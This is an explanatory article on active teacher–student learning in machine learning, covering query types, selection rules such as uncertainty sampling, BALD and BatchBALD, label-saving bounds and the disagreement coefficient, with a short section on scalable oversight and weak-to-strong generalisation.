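# Active teacher–student learning: letting the student choose what to ask

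## What does it mean for a student to question its teacher?

In active teacher–student learning, a machine learning system, called the student, chooses the questions it learns from, called queries. The student may be a classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories), an agent that acts in a game or on a computer, or a language model. The teacher answers the queries, and may be a person, an ordinary program, or another model that is stronger or weaker than the student. In passive learning, the student learns from examples it had no part in choosing, such as a set of labelled photographs supplied by engineers.

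The student is usually allowed to choose its questions because unlabelled cases tend to be plentiful and answers scarce. An answer may take a specialist's time. A student that already handles most cases correctly learns little from another answer about one of those cases, so a well-chosen query can teach it as much as many random ones.

### The query loop

The student begins with a set of hypotheses, meaning candidate rules that it has not yet ruled out. It then goes round a loop:

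1. It picks a query, usually one on which its surviving hypotheses disagree. Some students score every possible query first, for instance by expected information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty (in bits) that the answer will bring.
2. The teacher answers.
3. The student updates, dropping or downgrading the hypotheses that fit the answer badly.
4. It stops if it has used up its query budget, or if the surviving hypotheses agree closely enough. Otherwise it returns to the first step.

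Each query depends on the answers before it, and a questionnaire written in advance lacks exactly this.

How harshly the student should update depends on how far it can trust the answers. With a teacher that never errs, one contradiction is enough to discard a hypothesis. With a fallible teacher, or with cases that are themselves ambiguous, that would be reckless. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Mentored Learning*, start from a more patient rule. After $t$ cases the student keeps a hypothesis $h$ only if

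$$L_t(h) \le L_t(\hat h_t) + 2\Delta_t,$$

where $L_t$ is the error on the answers so far (weighted, because the student asked about only some of the cases), $\hat h_t$ is the hypothesis with the lowest such error, and $\Delta_t$ is a margin that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{t}$. Early on, almost everything survives. Later, a hypothesis has to keep pace with the best one.

A student can list its hypotheses explicitly only when the problem is small. In most real problems the list would be far too long to write down, so the student has to estimate its uncertainty indirectly. Even a student that has narrowed its hypotheses down to one can be wrong, because the true rule may never have been among them.

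### One rule, learned three ways

Suppose a post-office clerk accepts parcels up to some weight limit, and a student has to learn it. Parcels weigh a whole number of kilograms from 1 to 16, and the limit is one of those numbers, so there are sixteen hypotheses. The true limit is 11 kilograms.

A passive student watches parcels arrive. It can be certain of the limit only once it has seen the clerk accept an 11 kg parcel and refuse a 12 kg one. If all weights are equally common, this takes 24 parcels on average. (A student content to be nearly right could stop a good deal sooner.)

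An active student first asks about 9 kg. The clerk would accept it, so the limit is between 9 and 16. The student then asks about 13 (refused), 11 (accepted) and 12 (refused), which leaves only 11. Each answer halves the number of possible limits, so four answers are enough wherever the limit lies.

In the third arrangement, the clerk picks the examples. Because the clerk knows the limit, two examples are enough to show where it is. The clerk holds up an 11 kg parcel and accepts it, then holds up a 12 kg parcel and refuses it.

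Learning theorists measure this last arrangement by its teaching dimension. Each rule in a class has a smallest set of labelled examples that fits that rule and no other, and the teaching dimension is the size of the largest of these sets. For the parcels it is 2. In the worst case, a student that asks about single cases needs at least as many answers as the teaching dimension, because by the time it is certain, its answers have excluded every rule but one, and a teacher could have used those same answers to teach the rule. *Queries Revisited* (Angluin, 2001) reviews this measure alongside several others used to bound the number of queries.

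The number of questions a student needs can be far above the lower bound. Suppose the rule accepts one secret string of $n$ binary digits and rejects all others. A teacher needs only one example, the string itself. A student that asks about one string at a time may hear "no" $2^n - 1$ times, which is over a million for twenty digits. Angluin (1988) proved this in *Queries and Concept Learning* by imagining an opponent who has not settled on a string, answers "no" to every guess, and crosses that guess off. Each answer eliminates only one hypothesis, so choosing queries cleverly does not reduce the number needed.

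The teacher cannot always choose the examples, because doing so requires knowing both the rule and which hypotheses the student is still considering. Answering the student's queries requires much less knowledge. For example, a clerk who cannot state the weight limit for parcels may still be able to tell whether to accept one by lifting it. Much human judgement seems to work this way, which is one reason to let the student ask when nobody can write the rule down.

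In *A Computational Model of Teacher-Student Co-Adaptation*, Balzan, Santos and colleagues (2025) simulated a teacher who lacked the second kind of knowledge. Three groups of thirty students had to identify a concept from fifteen features, and the groups differed in which features they could see. The baseline teachers stopped before every student had identified the concept. Letting students ask questions fixed this, but so did making the teacher carry on, so much of the problem was the stopping rule. Combining student questions with a teacher that adapted to the groups had a clearer advantage. Once the teacher had built up experience of the groups, this combination needed fewer steps on average than asking alone or any of the teacher-led controls. Balzan, Santos and colleagues stress that this result comes from a small artificial world.

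Asking worked less well in *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* (2016), in which Amir, Kamar and colleagues trained an agent to play Pac-Man by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards). The teacher was an expert agent that could give only a limited amount of advice. In the best method, the teacher watched constantly and stepped in when the student was about to make a wrong move at an important moment. After 200 training games with the teacher, this method gave an average score of about 3,056, against 2,688 for the next best. A beginner can't reliably judge which moments matter, so it often asks at the wrong ones. Constant watching demands a lot of the teacher's attention, but a compromise in which the student called for attention and the teacher then decided whether to advise kept similar gains with less watching.

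In both studies the teacher understood the task better than the student did, which favours letting the teacher take the lead. *Improving Reinforcement Learning with Human Assistance* (2021) lists the general question of who should lead as unsolved, because the student may be able to recognise gaps in its own knowledge while the teacher may know what matters. On that account, the value of a query depends on the student's uncertainty, the quality of the teacher's advice and the resources needed to get it.

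### Where queries come from

In most practical systems, the student compares a large pool of unanswered cases and sends the most useful ones to the teacher. In a stream, the setting Cao and colleagues analyse, cases arrive one at a time, and the student must decide whether to ask about each one or let it pass. A stream suits a system already in use, but the student has to make its earliest decisions with the least information.

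The student can also invent its cases. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (Fernando, Rubin and Gopinath, 2025) gives an example in which the teacher is a program. An analyst has a parser for the data format JSON, which checks whether text is valid. The analyst cannot read the parser's source code and wants to know exactly which texts it accepts. A passive student would get sample strings, perhaps from the documentation, marked valid or invalid, while an active student can run the parser on any string it chooses. Inventing strings works well here because the parser can judge any string and can be run as often as the student needs.

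Letting the student make up its own cases works less well when the cases have to look real. Angluin gave the example of X-rays of possible tumours, where a system would have to fabricate a convincing X-ray to ask about a particular combination of features. Choosing from a pool of real cases avoids this problem, but the student can then ask only about cases in the pool.

### What a query asks for

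In the simplest query, the student asks for a label, such as "is this parcel acceptable?", and gets one bit in reply. Angluin calls this a membership query, meaning a question about whether a case belongs to the set the rule picks out.

In a comparison, the student asks which of two things is better. The teacher can often answer this more easily than give a score. Comparisons are common in training reward models, which learn from human judgements to score the behaviour of other systems. Formally, they are not very unusual. Angluin's running example is a student learning the rules of poker, where each case is a pair of hands and the student asks whether the first beats the second.

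An agent may ask its teacher which action to take in its current situation. *Improving Reinforcement Learning with Human Assistance* suggests that this helps most when the agent has many actions to choose from. When the teacher cannot make low-level decisions quickly, it may be better for them to rate what the agent did.

Language models have made it practical to ask for an explanation in ordinary words. An answer such as "We stop at eleven kilos" replaces four yes-or-no answers. However, the student has to interpret the sentence correctly, and people sometimes give reasons that do not match how they decide.

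Finally, the student can propose an entire rule, and the teacher either confirms it or returns a counterexample. Angluin calls this an equivalence query. In the poker example, the student might propose that the first hand wins whenever it holds two or three cards of equal value, and the teacher could reply with a pair of twos that loses to a pair of jacks. Angluin also defined four related queries, in which the student asks whether the set of cases its rule covers lies inside the true set, contains it, doesn't overlap with it, or together with it covers all possible cases.

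A student that may propose any rule can learn very efficiently from counterexamples by proposing the majority vote of its remaining hypotheses. Any counterexample then refutes at least half of them, so the student needs at most about $\log_2 N$ queries to search $N$ hypotheses. For the secret string of twenty digits, this reduces the number of queries from a million to twenty.

The teacher must be able to check a whole rule, though, and Angluin accepted that this may be too much to ask of a human expert. She proposed instead to draw cases at random, have them classified, and use the first one that contradicts the rule as the counterexample. If enough random cases agree with the rule, it is probably close to correct. Random cases also reveal things the student would not think to ask about. If the clerk refuses parcels over a metre long as well as heavy ones, a student that considers only weight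 has no reason to ask about length, but a random sample of parcels will eventually include a long one.

Answers can also contain more information than the query requires. Many parsers report whether adding more text could have made a rejected string valid. Fernando and colleagues built a student that uses this extra information, and proved that for most languages of practical interest it needs fewer queries than the classical method, which uses only "valid" or "invalid" answers.

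### How the idea developed

That classical method is L\*, which Angluin published in 1987. It learns the rule behind a simple formal language by using membership and equivalence queries together. Programs that questioned their users already existed. Angluin pointed to Shapiro's debugging system of the early 1980s, which asked the programmer questions to pinpoint errors in Prolog code. In her 1988 paper, she studied the kinds of query themselves and proved what each could and could not achieve.

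The origin of agents that ask for advice is less clear. Balzan and colleagues credit *A Teaching Method for Reinforcement Learning* (Clouse and Utgoff, 1992) with simulated students that requested guidance when uncertain. For advice that the student initiates, Amir and colleagues cite Clouse's doctoral thesis, *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning* (1996). They attribute to it the rule that the student asks when the estimated values of the available actions are close together. The thesis is the safer reference for an agent that itself asks for advice.

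Large language models can now serve as either teacher or student. Cao and colleagues describe large pre-trained models teaching other models, a job once done mostly by people or special-purpose programs. A language model acting as the student can ask questions in ordinary language, without being limited to a fixed set of question types.

### Scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalisation

Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems where good human judgement is scarce, expensive or unreliable. The term has covered two rather different aims. The first is to reduce the time and money that good supervision takes. For example, a reviewer who can judge any of ten thousand code changes, but has time for only two hundred, needs help deciding which to review. The second is to help people judge work they could not have judged unaided, for example by giving them an AI assistant that points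 out flaws. Letting the student choose its questions directly serves the first aim. It does much less for a reviewer who cannot follow the code, because even the most informative question gets a poor answer from someone who does not know. At best, the student can favour questions its teacher can answer.

Weak-to-strong generalisation occurs when a strong student, trained on a weak teacher's answers, becomes more accurate than that teacher. For example, a small model might answer 70% of questions correctly, and a larger model trained on its answers, including the mistakes, might reach 80%. A plausible explanation is that the larger model already had most of the relevant knowledge, and the teacher's answers mainly showed it which task to perform. If the teacher's mistakes follow a pattern, however, the student may learn that pattern too. In its basic form this training is passive, because the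 student receives the teacher's answers on cases that someone else selected. Whether the student would do better by choosing the cases itself is a separate question.

### Loose uses of "active" and "proactive"

As Balzan and colleagues note, active learning in education covers participation and engagement in general, whereas in machine learning it means selecting queries. "Proactive" is used even less consistently. *Improving Reinforcement Learning with Human Assistance* applies it to the teacher, who offers guidance before anyone requests it, while other work applies it to the student. Some methods with "active" or "proactive" in their names, including Alice, a method for training strong language models with weaker ones, let the student revise or improve on the teacher's answers without ever having it query the teacher. Such revision may well help, but it does not select questions to reduce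 the number of answers needed, and the theory of query learning gives no guarantee for it.

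## How does the student choose its next question?

The student has to score candidate questions before it knows any of the answers. The scoring rules differ mainly in how they define uncertainty.

### Uncertainty sampling

The simplest rule is uncertainty sampling, in which the student asks about the case whose answer it is least able to predict. When the answer is yes or no, that is the case $x$ whose predicted probability of a yes lies closest to one half:

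$$x^* = \arg\min_x \left| p(\text{yes} \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2} \right|.$$

The rule needs one trained model that produces probabilities and nothing else, which makes it cheap.

Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, named the method while training programs to recognise news stories on rare topics. If one story in a thousand belongs to a topic, a random sample of 500 will more often than not contain no example of it. Their student started with three headlines on the topic. It then scored a pool of 319,463 headlines, obtained labels for four of those with scores nearest to one half, retrained, and repeated this 249 times. In the best case, this cut the number of labels needed by a factor of 500. However, all ten topics they tested were rare, covering at most about one headline in 200 each, and random sampling works worst on rare topics.

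They also tried having the student ask about the headlines it rated most likely to be on topic, much as a search engine learns from the results a user marks as relevant. This works less well as the student improves, presumably because the teacher then confirms what the student already predicts.

With more than two possible answers, there are several ways to measure uncertainty. The student can look at the probability of its top answer, at the margin between its top two, or at the entropy of the whole prediction,

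$$H[y \mid x] = -\sum_y p(y \mid x)\log_2 p(y \mid x),$$

which is 0 bits when the student is certain and largest when every answer is equally likely. These can disagree. Suppose the student splits its prediction 50–50 between two answers on one case, and 40–20–20–20 between four answers on another. The margin rule picks the first case, while the other two rules pick the second.

Lewis and Gale acknowledged that a single model tends to underestimate how uncertain it should be. Many models can usually fit a small set of answers, so one may make a confident prediction about a case where another, equally consistent with the answers, would predict the opposite.

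### Query by committee

Query by committee deals with this by keeping several models that all fit the answers so far, and asking where they disagree. Lewis and Gale credit the idea to Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky. In that version the student draws two hypotheses at random from those still consistent with every answer, and asks about a case only if the two classify it differently. With a larger committee of $C$ members, a common score is the entropy of the votes,

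$$-\sum_y \frac{V(y)}{C}\log_2\frac{V(y)}{C},$$

where $V(y)$ is the number of members voting for answer $y$. A committee of four that splits 2–2 scores 1 bit, a 3–1 split scores 0.81, and a unanimous vote scores 0.

The student needs several models that differ in a meaningful way. For small problems, it can sample them directly. Training a committee of neural networks takes a lot of computation, so researchers often use dropout instead. They switch off random parts of one network and treat each resulting version as a separate committee member.

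Counting votes discards each member's confidence. Two members that favor opposite answers by 51–49 count as just as divided as two that are certain of opposite answers, even though only the second pair has a real disagreement for the teacher to settle.

### Expected information gain

Expected information gain measures what the student actually wants from an answer, which is to know more about which hypothesis $h$ is true. Let $D$ stand for the answers so far. The student's uncertainty is $H[h \mid D]$ before the query and $H[h \mid D, x, y]$ after it. Since the student does not yet know $y$, it averages over the answers it might get:

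$$\text{EIG}(x) = H[h \mid D] - \mathbb{E}_y\, H[h \mid D, x, y].$$

Taken literally, this is a lot of work. With 10,000 candidate queries and five possible answers to each, the student would have to update all its beliefs 50,000 times to choose one question. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, avoided this by turning the formula round. The joint uncertainty about the hypothesis and the answer can be broken up in either order:

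$$H[h] + H[y \mid h] = H[y] + H[h \mid y].$$

Moving terms across gives $H[h] - H[h \mid y] = H[y] - H[y \mid h]$. In other words, the answer reveals as much about the hypothesis as the hypothesis would reveal about the answer. So

$$\text{EIG}(x) = H[y \mid x, D] - \mathbb{E}_h\, H[y \mid x, h].$$

The first term is the entropy of the predicted answer after averaging the predictions of all the hypotheses. The second is the entropy the student expects to remain in the answer once it knows the true hypothesis. Both come from the student's current beliefs, so it doesn't have to work out how each possible answer would change them. The score is high when the averaged prediction is uncertain but each hypothesis strongly favors one answer, which means the hypotheses disagree. Houlsby and colleagues therefore called the rule Bayesian active learning by disagreement, or BALD. In practice, a committee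 can replace the full set of hypotheses, with each member contributing its probabilities instead of a single vote.

If the teacher never errs and every case has a definite answer, each hypothesis predicts one answer with certainty. The second term is then zero, and only the entropy of the split is left. For a yes-or-no question on which a share $p$ of the hypotheses (weighted by their probability) predicts a yes,

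$$\text{EIG}(x) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

This peaks at $p = \tfrac12$, so the best query splits the hypotheses as evenly as possible. The student learning the parcel limit did this when it asked about 9 kg first. Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, call this special case generalised binary search and note that for yes-or-no answers it is the same as uncertainty sampling. That holds only if the prediction averages over all the hypotheses, since a single model's prediction may be quite different from the average.

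Suppose a student has eight equally likely hypotheses, so that it is missing $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. It can ask one of these questions:

| Question | What the hypotheses predict | Entropy of the predicted answer | Entropy left if the student knew the true hypothesis | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Four say yes, four say no | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| B | One says yes, seven say no | 0.54 bits | 0 bits | 0.54 bits |
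| C | All eight give a 50% chance of yes | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Question A always leaves four hypotheses, or 2 bits of uncertainty. Question B identifies the true hypothesis one time in eight and otherwise leaves seven hypotheses, or 2.81 bits. It therefore leaves 2.46 bits on average, a gain of 0.54 bits. The teacher answers question C by tossing a coin, so all eight hypotheses remain possible, with their probabilities unchanged.

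Uncertainty sampling scores A and C the same, because the predicted chance of a yes is one half for both. A student that uses it may keep returning to coin-toss questions, and Houlsby and colleagues cite demonstrations of this. *Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a student learns which words have positive or negative connotations. People will disagree about a neutral word like "table", but their disagreement is noise that would remain even if the student knew the rule perfectly.

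Most questions fall somewhere between A and C. If the teacher gets question A wrong one time in ten, the second term rises to 0.47 bits and the gain falls to 0.53, slightly less than the student would get from an error-free answer to B. To calculate this, the student needs to estimate how often the teacher errs on each kind of case. *Interactive Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2023) instead lets the student decline to classify uncertain cases, with a controlled penalty for doing so. The student then has less reason to query cases that are coin tosses.

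The rule is also greedy, meaning it picks the best next question without planning the ones after it. Finding the best set of questions is computationally intractable in general, but Houlsby and colleagues cite theoretical results in which greedy selection does nearly as well as the best set.

### Choosing several questions at once

Retraining a large model after every answer is slow, and a specialist would rather label fifty scans in one sitting than one a day for fifty days. So the student often has to send a batch of queries. Choosing the highest-scoring ones can fill the batch with near-duplicates, because near-identical queries have near-identical scores. In the example above, two copies of question A would score 1 bit each, but the student would learn nothing from the second.

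Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, score the batch as a whole:

$$\text{EIG}(x_1, \dots, x_b) = H[y_1, \dots, y_b \mid D] - \mathbb{E}_h\, H[y_1, \dots, y_b \mid h].$$

For two copies of question A, this gives 1 bit, as it should. The student needs the same committee as before, but must now work out how the members' predictions vary together. The computation grows quickly, because ten questions with ten possible answers each have ten billion combined outcomes. Kirsch and colleagues build the batch one query at a time, and estimate the entropy by sampling when the batch has more than about four queries. They prove that a batch built this way has at least 63% of the joint score of the best possible batch.

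The first test of both approaches used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with three slightly different copies of every digit in the pool and labels requested in batches of ten. Taking the ten highest individual scores did worse than choosing at random, while joint scoring still worked well. The difference was smaller on the ordinary collection, where joint scoring reached 95% accuracy after a median of 200 labels, compared with 250 for individual scoring.

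Other methods look for variety without using the student's predictions at all. Core-set selection tries to leave no case in the pool far from a labelled one. A simple version picks the case furthest from anything in the labelled set $L$:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \min_{x' \in L} d(x, x').$$

This method needs only a distance $d$ between cases, so its choices are only as good as that distance. It may also use queries on unusual cases that the student already handles correctly.

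### Allowing for the teacher's time

A bit of information is a bargain if it takes the teacher two seconds and a poor buy if it takes an hour. The obvious correction is to divide the gain by the expected cost of the answer,

$$R(x) = \frac{\text{EIG}(x)}{\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}(x)]},$$

which measures the student's progress in bits per second, or per pound. It requires a model of what each answer will cost, and that has to come from data.

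Martín-Urcelay and colleagues collected such data for the word-connotation task. They compared three kinds of query: labelling one word as positive or negative; selecting the most positive (or most negative) word from a list and labelling it; and ranking a whole list and marking where the positive words end. Ranking four words this way has 120 possible outcomes, compared with two for labelling a single word.

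The learning experiments used simulated annotators, which based their answers on a score drawn for each word from the range of ratings real people had given it. When the student chose the words, it needed about 1,300 labels, about 500 selections from four words, or 196 rankings of four words to reach 75% accuracy. The reported saving of up to 85% is for rankings compared with labels.

Most of that saving comes from the form of the question. With rankings of four randomly chosen words, the student reached the same accuracy after 315 queries, compared with 1,300 labels it had chosen carefully. Letting the student choose which words to have ranked reduced the 315 queries to 196, a useful but much smaller saving.

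Counting queries also overstates the advantage of rankings, because each ranking takes longer to answer. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues timed people recruited online, 83 for selections and 63 for rankings. A label took about 4.4 seconds, a selection from four words 6.5 seconds, and a ranking of four words 17.3 seconds. Multiplying these times by the number of queries gives about 95 minutes for the labels, 54 for the selections and 57 for the rankings. Rankings need 85% fewer queries than labels, but by this estimate they save only about 40% of the time, and selections save about as much.

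When the student chose the type of question and the length of the list by gain per second, the saving in time rose to more than 57% over chosen labels. For the interface tested, the best choice was to have people rank ten words at a time, the longest list considered. This result depended heavily on the measured response times, and with a different set of assumed times, the best choice was to have people select between two words. The analysis also assumes that answers do not get worse as people tire, which is doubtful when someone ranks ten words at a time for most of an hour. The time saving is a prediction, because no classifier was trained on live answers from the people whose speed was measured.

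### When more information doesn't improve the decision

Expected information gain counts every distinction between hypotheses as useful. Suppose a patient should get the same treatment under seven of the eight hypotheses above and a different one under the eighth, and question B singles out the eighth. Without asking anything, the student would choose the treatment that fits the seven and be wrong one time in eight.

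Question A, the most informative, does not reduce the student's error rate. Half the time, the answer rules out the eighth hypothesis. The other half, the eighth is among four remaining hypotheses, so the student still chooses the common treatment and is wrong one time in four. Overall, the student is wrong one time in eight, the same as before asking. Question B yields about half as much information but eliminates every error.

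A student that cares about the decision can score queries by how much they reduce its expected loss:

$$\min_a \mathbb{E}[\ell(a,h) \mid D] - \mathbb{E}_y \min_a \mathbb{E}[\ell(a,h) \mid D,x,y],$$

where $\ell(a,h)$ is the loss from taking action $a$ when $h$ is true. This is closer to what most people want from a student, but it brings back the expensive updates for every possible answer. Houlsby and colleagues add that the loss may be unknown in advance, or that the same model may have to serve several purposes. Information gain is a sensible default in those cases.

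They also describe a compromise, in which the student counts only the information it gains about the quantities that matter. For the patient, what matters is whether the eighth hypothesis is true. Question A then scores 0.14 bits and question B scores 0.54, which ranks them correctly without anyone having to specify how bad each mistake would be.

### Where the scores mislead

All the rules that use predictions calculate the value of an answer from the student's own beliefs, so a better formula does not help much if those beliefs are poor. The scores are least reliable at the start, when the student has almost nothing to base a prediction on. Lewis and Gale warned that without a reasonable first classifier, a student looking for a rare topic may sample more or less at random for a long time before it finds an example. Their three starting headlines solved this, but somebody had to find those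 headlines. *Active learning*, an overview from the engineering association IEEE, notes that the first rounds are often random for this reason. It also reports that in a benchmark on tabular data, carefully implemented uncertainty sampling beat more elaborate rules on many problems.

A larger problem is that the questions a student finds hardest may be ones it cannot learn from. In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested eight selection methods, including uncertainty sampling, BALD and core-set selection, with five models on four sets of questions about pictures. In almost every case the methods did no better than random choice, and sometimes they did worse. They still failed to beat random choice when the student began with half the data already labelled, or when the task had only 20 possible answers.

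The trouble came from large groups of questions in the pool that the models never learned to answer, such as "What is the word on the wall?", which requires reading text in the picture, or questions that depend on outside knowledge. Karamcheti and colleagues call these collective outliers. They found them by tracking each model's confidence in the right answer during training and picking out the examples where it stayed low. The selection methods kept selecting these examples. When the researchers removed some of them from the pool, choosing queries began to reduce the number of labels needed, and the reduction grew as they removed more.

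BALD failed too, even though it is designed to ignore hopeless questions, because it only discounts noise that the student's hypotheses represent as noise. A question about a word on a wall has a definite answer, but the versions of the model disagree about it, so BALD scores the question as informative even though the model has no way to learn from the answer. A common remedy for outliers is to multiply each score by how similar the case is to the rest of the pool. That works for a single freak example, but it may do little for collective outliers, because they have plenty of neighbours.

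Language models add another difficulty because they do not reliably track their own uncertainty. Li and colleagues point to a puzzle in which a model must work out three hidden logic circuits by asking for one output at a time. The best result reported for a frontier model on that benchmark, published in 2025, was about 40% of circuits correct, though newer models may well do better. The score also mixes several skills, since a model can ask good questions and still draw the wrong conclusion from the answers. A language model's statement that it is "80% sure" is not necessarily a probability that any of these formulas can use. Researchers have tried training language models to imitate a program that calculates information gain.

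### Confident errors

The failures above waste queries. A student can also be confidently wrong about something and so never ask about it. Expected information gain can never exceed the entropy of the predicted answer. If the student is 99% sure of a "yes", that entropy is 0.08 bits, so almost any other query will score higher. A "no" would teach the student a lot, but the student gives that outcome a weight of only 1% when it scores the query.

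The earlier student is in this position because it considered only weight, while the clerk also refused long parcels. Once it knows that the clerk accepts 9 kg parcels, every hypothesis it still holds predicts that the clerk will accept a long 2 kg parcel, so the expected gain from asking is zero. A committee would not help, because all its members would also consider only weight. A larger query budget would not help either, because the student would use the extra queries on parcels near the weight limit and become more confident in a rule that leaves out length.

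The student can't detect the problem from the answers it has collected either. It chose those cases, so its error rate on them is a poor guide to its overall error rate. A random audit, in which the teacher also answers some randomly drawn queries, gives a fair estimate, but it can require many answers when errors are rare. If the student is confidently wrong on 1% of cases, it takes about 300 random queries to have a 95% chance of finding at least one such case.

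## How many questions does choosing save when the teacher is reliable?

With a teacher that always answers correctly, choosing questions can cut the number of answers a student needs from thousands to about a dozen, or it can save nothing. The saving depends mostly on the kind of rule the student has to learn and on how hard it is to find a first example of each answer.

### Finding a cut-off

Suppose the post-office clerk adds a surcharge to every parcel above a certain weight, and weights can now take any value, not just whole kilograms. The student wants to be 95% sure of finding a rule that misjudges at most one parcel in 1,000.

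A passive student watches random parcels and puts its cut-off at the lightest one that drew a surcharge. It can then be wrong only about parcels between the true cut-off and that one. Picture the band of weights just above the true cut-off that contains one parcel in 1,000. If any parcel the student has seen falls in this band, its rule is accurate enough. The chance that $n$ random parcels all miss the band is $0.999^n$, which drops to 5% when

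$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995.$$

So the passive student needs about 3,000 labels. Guessing that the surcharge starts midway between the heaviest ordinary parcel and the lightest surcharged one would roughly halve that number, but ten times the accuracy would still take ten times as many labels.

An active student takes the same 3,000 parcels without any answers and sorts them by weight. The cut-off can fall in 3,001 places: below them all, above them all, or between two neighbours. The student asks about the middle parcel, discards the half that the answer rules out, and repeats. Twelve answers are enough, because $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ is more than 3,001. The student then knows what the clerk would say about all 3,000 parcels, so it can arrive at the same rule as the passive student, with the same guarantee.

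To keep its error below $\varepsilon$ with at most a $\delta$ chance of failure, the passive student needs about $\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$ labels, and the active student needs about the base-2 logarithm of that number. For an error rate of one in 10,000 and a 5% chance of failure, the passive student needs about 30,000 labels and the active student about 15. *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Langford and colleagues, 2016) describes this as an exponential improvement.

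The active student still needs the 3,000 parcels, so the argument works only where unlabelled cases are easy to get. It also assumes that a single cut-off exists. To check the finished rule without that assumption, the student would have to ask about roughly 3,000 random parcels and find no mistakes, which is as many answers as the passive student used.

### Rules with many features

Real classifiers usually weigh many features. The simplest kind, a linear separator, adds up the features with different weights and answers "yes" if the total is high enough. This divides the cases with a flat boundary. Dasgupta (2005), in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*, considered the most encouraging theoretical results at the time to be those for boundaries through the centre of data spread evenly in every direction. In that setting, with $d$ features and a target error of $\varepsilon$,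 an active student needs on the order of $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ labels and a passive one $d/\varepsilon$. For ten features and an error of 0.001, ignoring constants, that is about 100 labels compared with 10,000.

These conditions help the student in two ways. There are always cases close to the boundary to ask about, and half of all cases lie on each side, so the student finds examples of both answers almost at once. If the boundary can instead lie anywhere, it may cut off only a tiny cap of the data, and the student has to find that cap before it can work out where the edge is.

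### The disagreement coefficient

One number measures much of the difference between easy and hard problems. It applies most directly to a cautious student that looks at random cases and asks only when its surviving hypotheses disagree. If they all agree, the student fills in the answer itself, which is safe as long as the true rule is among them. Beygelzimer and colleagues trace this method to Cohn and colleagues (1994).

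How often such a student has to ask depends on how widely similar rules disagree. Call two rules close if they give different answers on only a small share of cases. Let $B(h,r)$ be all the rules in the class that differ from $h$ on at most a share $r$ of cases, and let $\text{Dis}(B)$ be all the cases on which at least two rules in $B$ disagree. The disagreement coefficient, which Hanneke introduced in 2007, is

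$$\theta(\varepsilon) = \sup_{h,\; r \ge \varepsilon} \frac{\Pr[\text{Dis}(B(h,r))]}{r}.$$

Each rule in the ball differs from $h$ on at most a share $r$ of cases, but different rules may differ from it on different cases. The coefficient divides the share of cases on which at least one of these rules differs from $h$ by $r$, and takes the largest ratio. For the surcharge, the rules in the ball have cut-offs just above or just below the true one. The parcels on which at least one of them differs from the true rule form a band containing at most a share $2r$ of all parcels, so the coefficient is 2.

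A rough calculation shows why this matters. Suppose every surviving hypothesis is within $r$ of the truth. The student then has to ask about at most a share $\theta r$ of the cases it sees. To halve the distance it needs on the order of $d/r$ cases with known answers, where $d$ now measures how flexible the class of rules is (its VC dimension, which is 1 for cut-offs). It fills in most of those answers for free and pays for about

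$$\theta r \times \frac{d}{r} = \theta d.$$

Reaching error $\varepsilon$ takes about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ halvings and roughly $\theta d \log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ labels in total. The bound that Beygelzimer and colleagues use has an extra logarithmic factor. If $\theta$ stays constant as the student aims for higher accuracy, the number of labels grows very slowly. If $\theta$ grows as fast as $1/\varepsilon$, this bound does not guarantee any saving.

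### Where the saving disappears

Suppose a machine shakes badly within one range of speeds, and the student has to find the range by testing one speed at a time. The range may be anywhere, and may be only slightly wider than a thousandth of all possible speeds. The student can divide the speeds into about 1,000 slots, any of which could be the whole range. Each test without shaking rules out only one slot, much as each "no" ruled out only one candidate for the secret string.

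Dasgupta showed that any student who can only ask for labels needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ of them to learn an arbitrary interval, the same order as random testing. The disagreement coefficient $\theta$ is consistent with this result. A rule that predicts shaking only within a narrow range of speeds is very close to the rule "it never shakes", because the two differ only inside that range. But such ranges together cover every speed, so $\theta$ is about $1/\varepsilon$.

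Once the student knows one speed at which the machine shakes, it can find each end of the range by binary search, using about ten tests per end for an error of around 0.001. Nearly all the tests go toward finding that first positive case. Lewis and Gale gave their student three headlines to start with, which spared it most of this search.

The lower bound concerns what the student can guarantee, and the student can have an accurate rule much sooner. If the machine shakes at a tenth of all speeds, random testing takes ten tries on average to find one of them, and binary search then finds the edges of the bad range. If the machine never shakes, a student that guesses "never" is right from the start. However, after 200 quiet tests the student still can't tell a machine that never shakes from one with a very narrow bad range. That uncertainty is acceptable in a music app that guesses which songs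 a listener dislikes, but an engineer certifying the machine has to rule out the narrow range, which means running most of the 1,000 tests.

### Asking the teacher to point out a mistake

People can often find a positive example directly. Beygelzimer and colleagues give the case of a hate speech filter. A random batch of text will probably contain no hate speech, but someone can quickly find some with a web search. Later, an editor may spot a clear example that the filter missed.

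Angluin's equivalence query is the obvious way to use this ability, but the student can learn little from it. The student proposes a rule, and the teacher returns a case the rule gets wrong. If the student proposes an interval slightly too wide, the teacher may return a point at its edge, and the student learns almost nothing from it about any other case.

Beygelzimer and colleagues therefore defined a stronger query, which they call SEARCH. The student presents all of its surviving hypotheses, and the teacher looks for a case that every one of them gets wrong. The student uses it together with a ladder of increasingly complicated classes of rules. For the shaking machine, it would go like this:

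1. The student starts with the single rule "it never shakes" and asks for a mistake. The teacher returns a speed at which the machine shakes.
2. That refutes the whole class, so the student moves up to rules with one range, and keeps only ranges that contain the known speed. The disagreement coefficient is now at most 4.
3. The student narrows down the range with ordinary label queries, then asks for another mistake.
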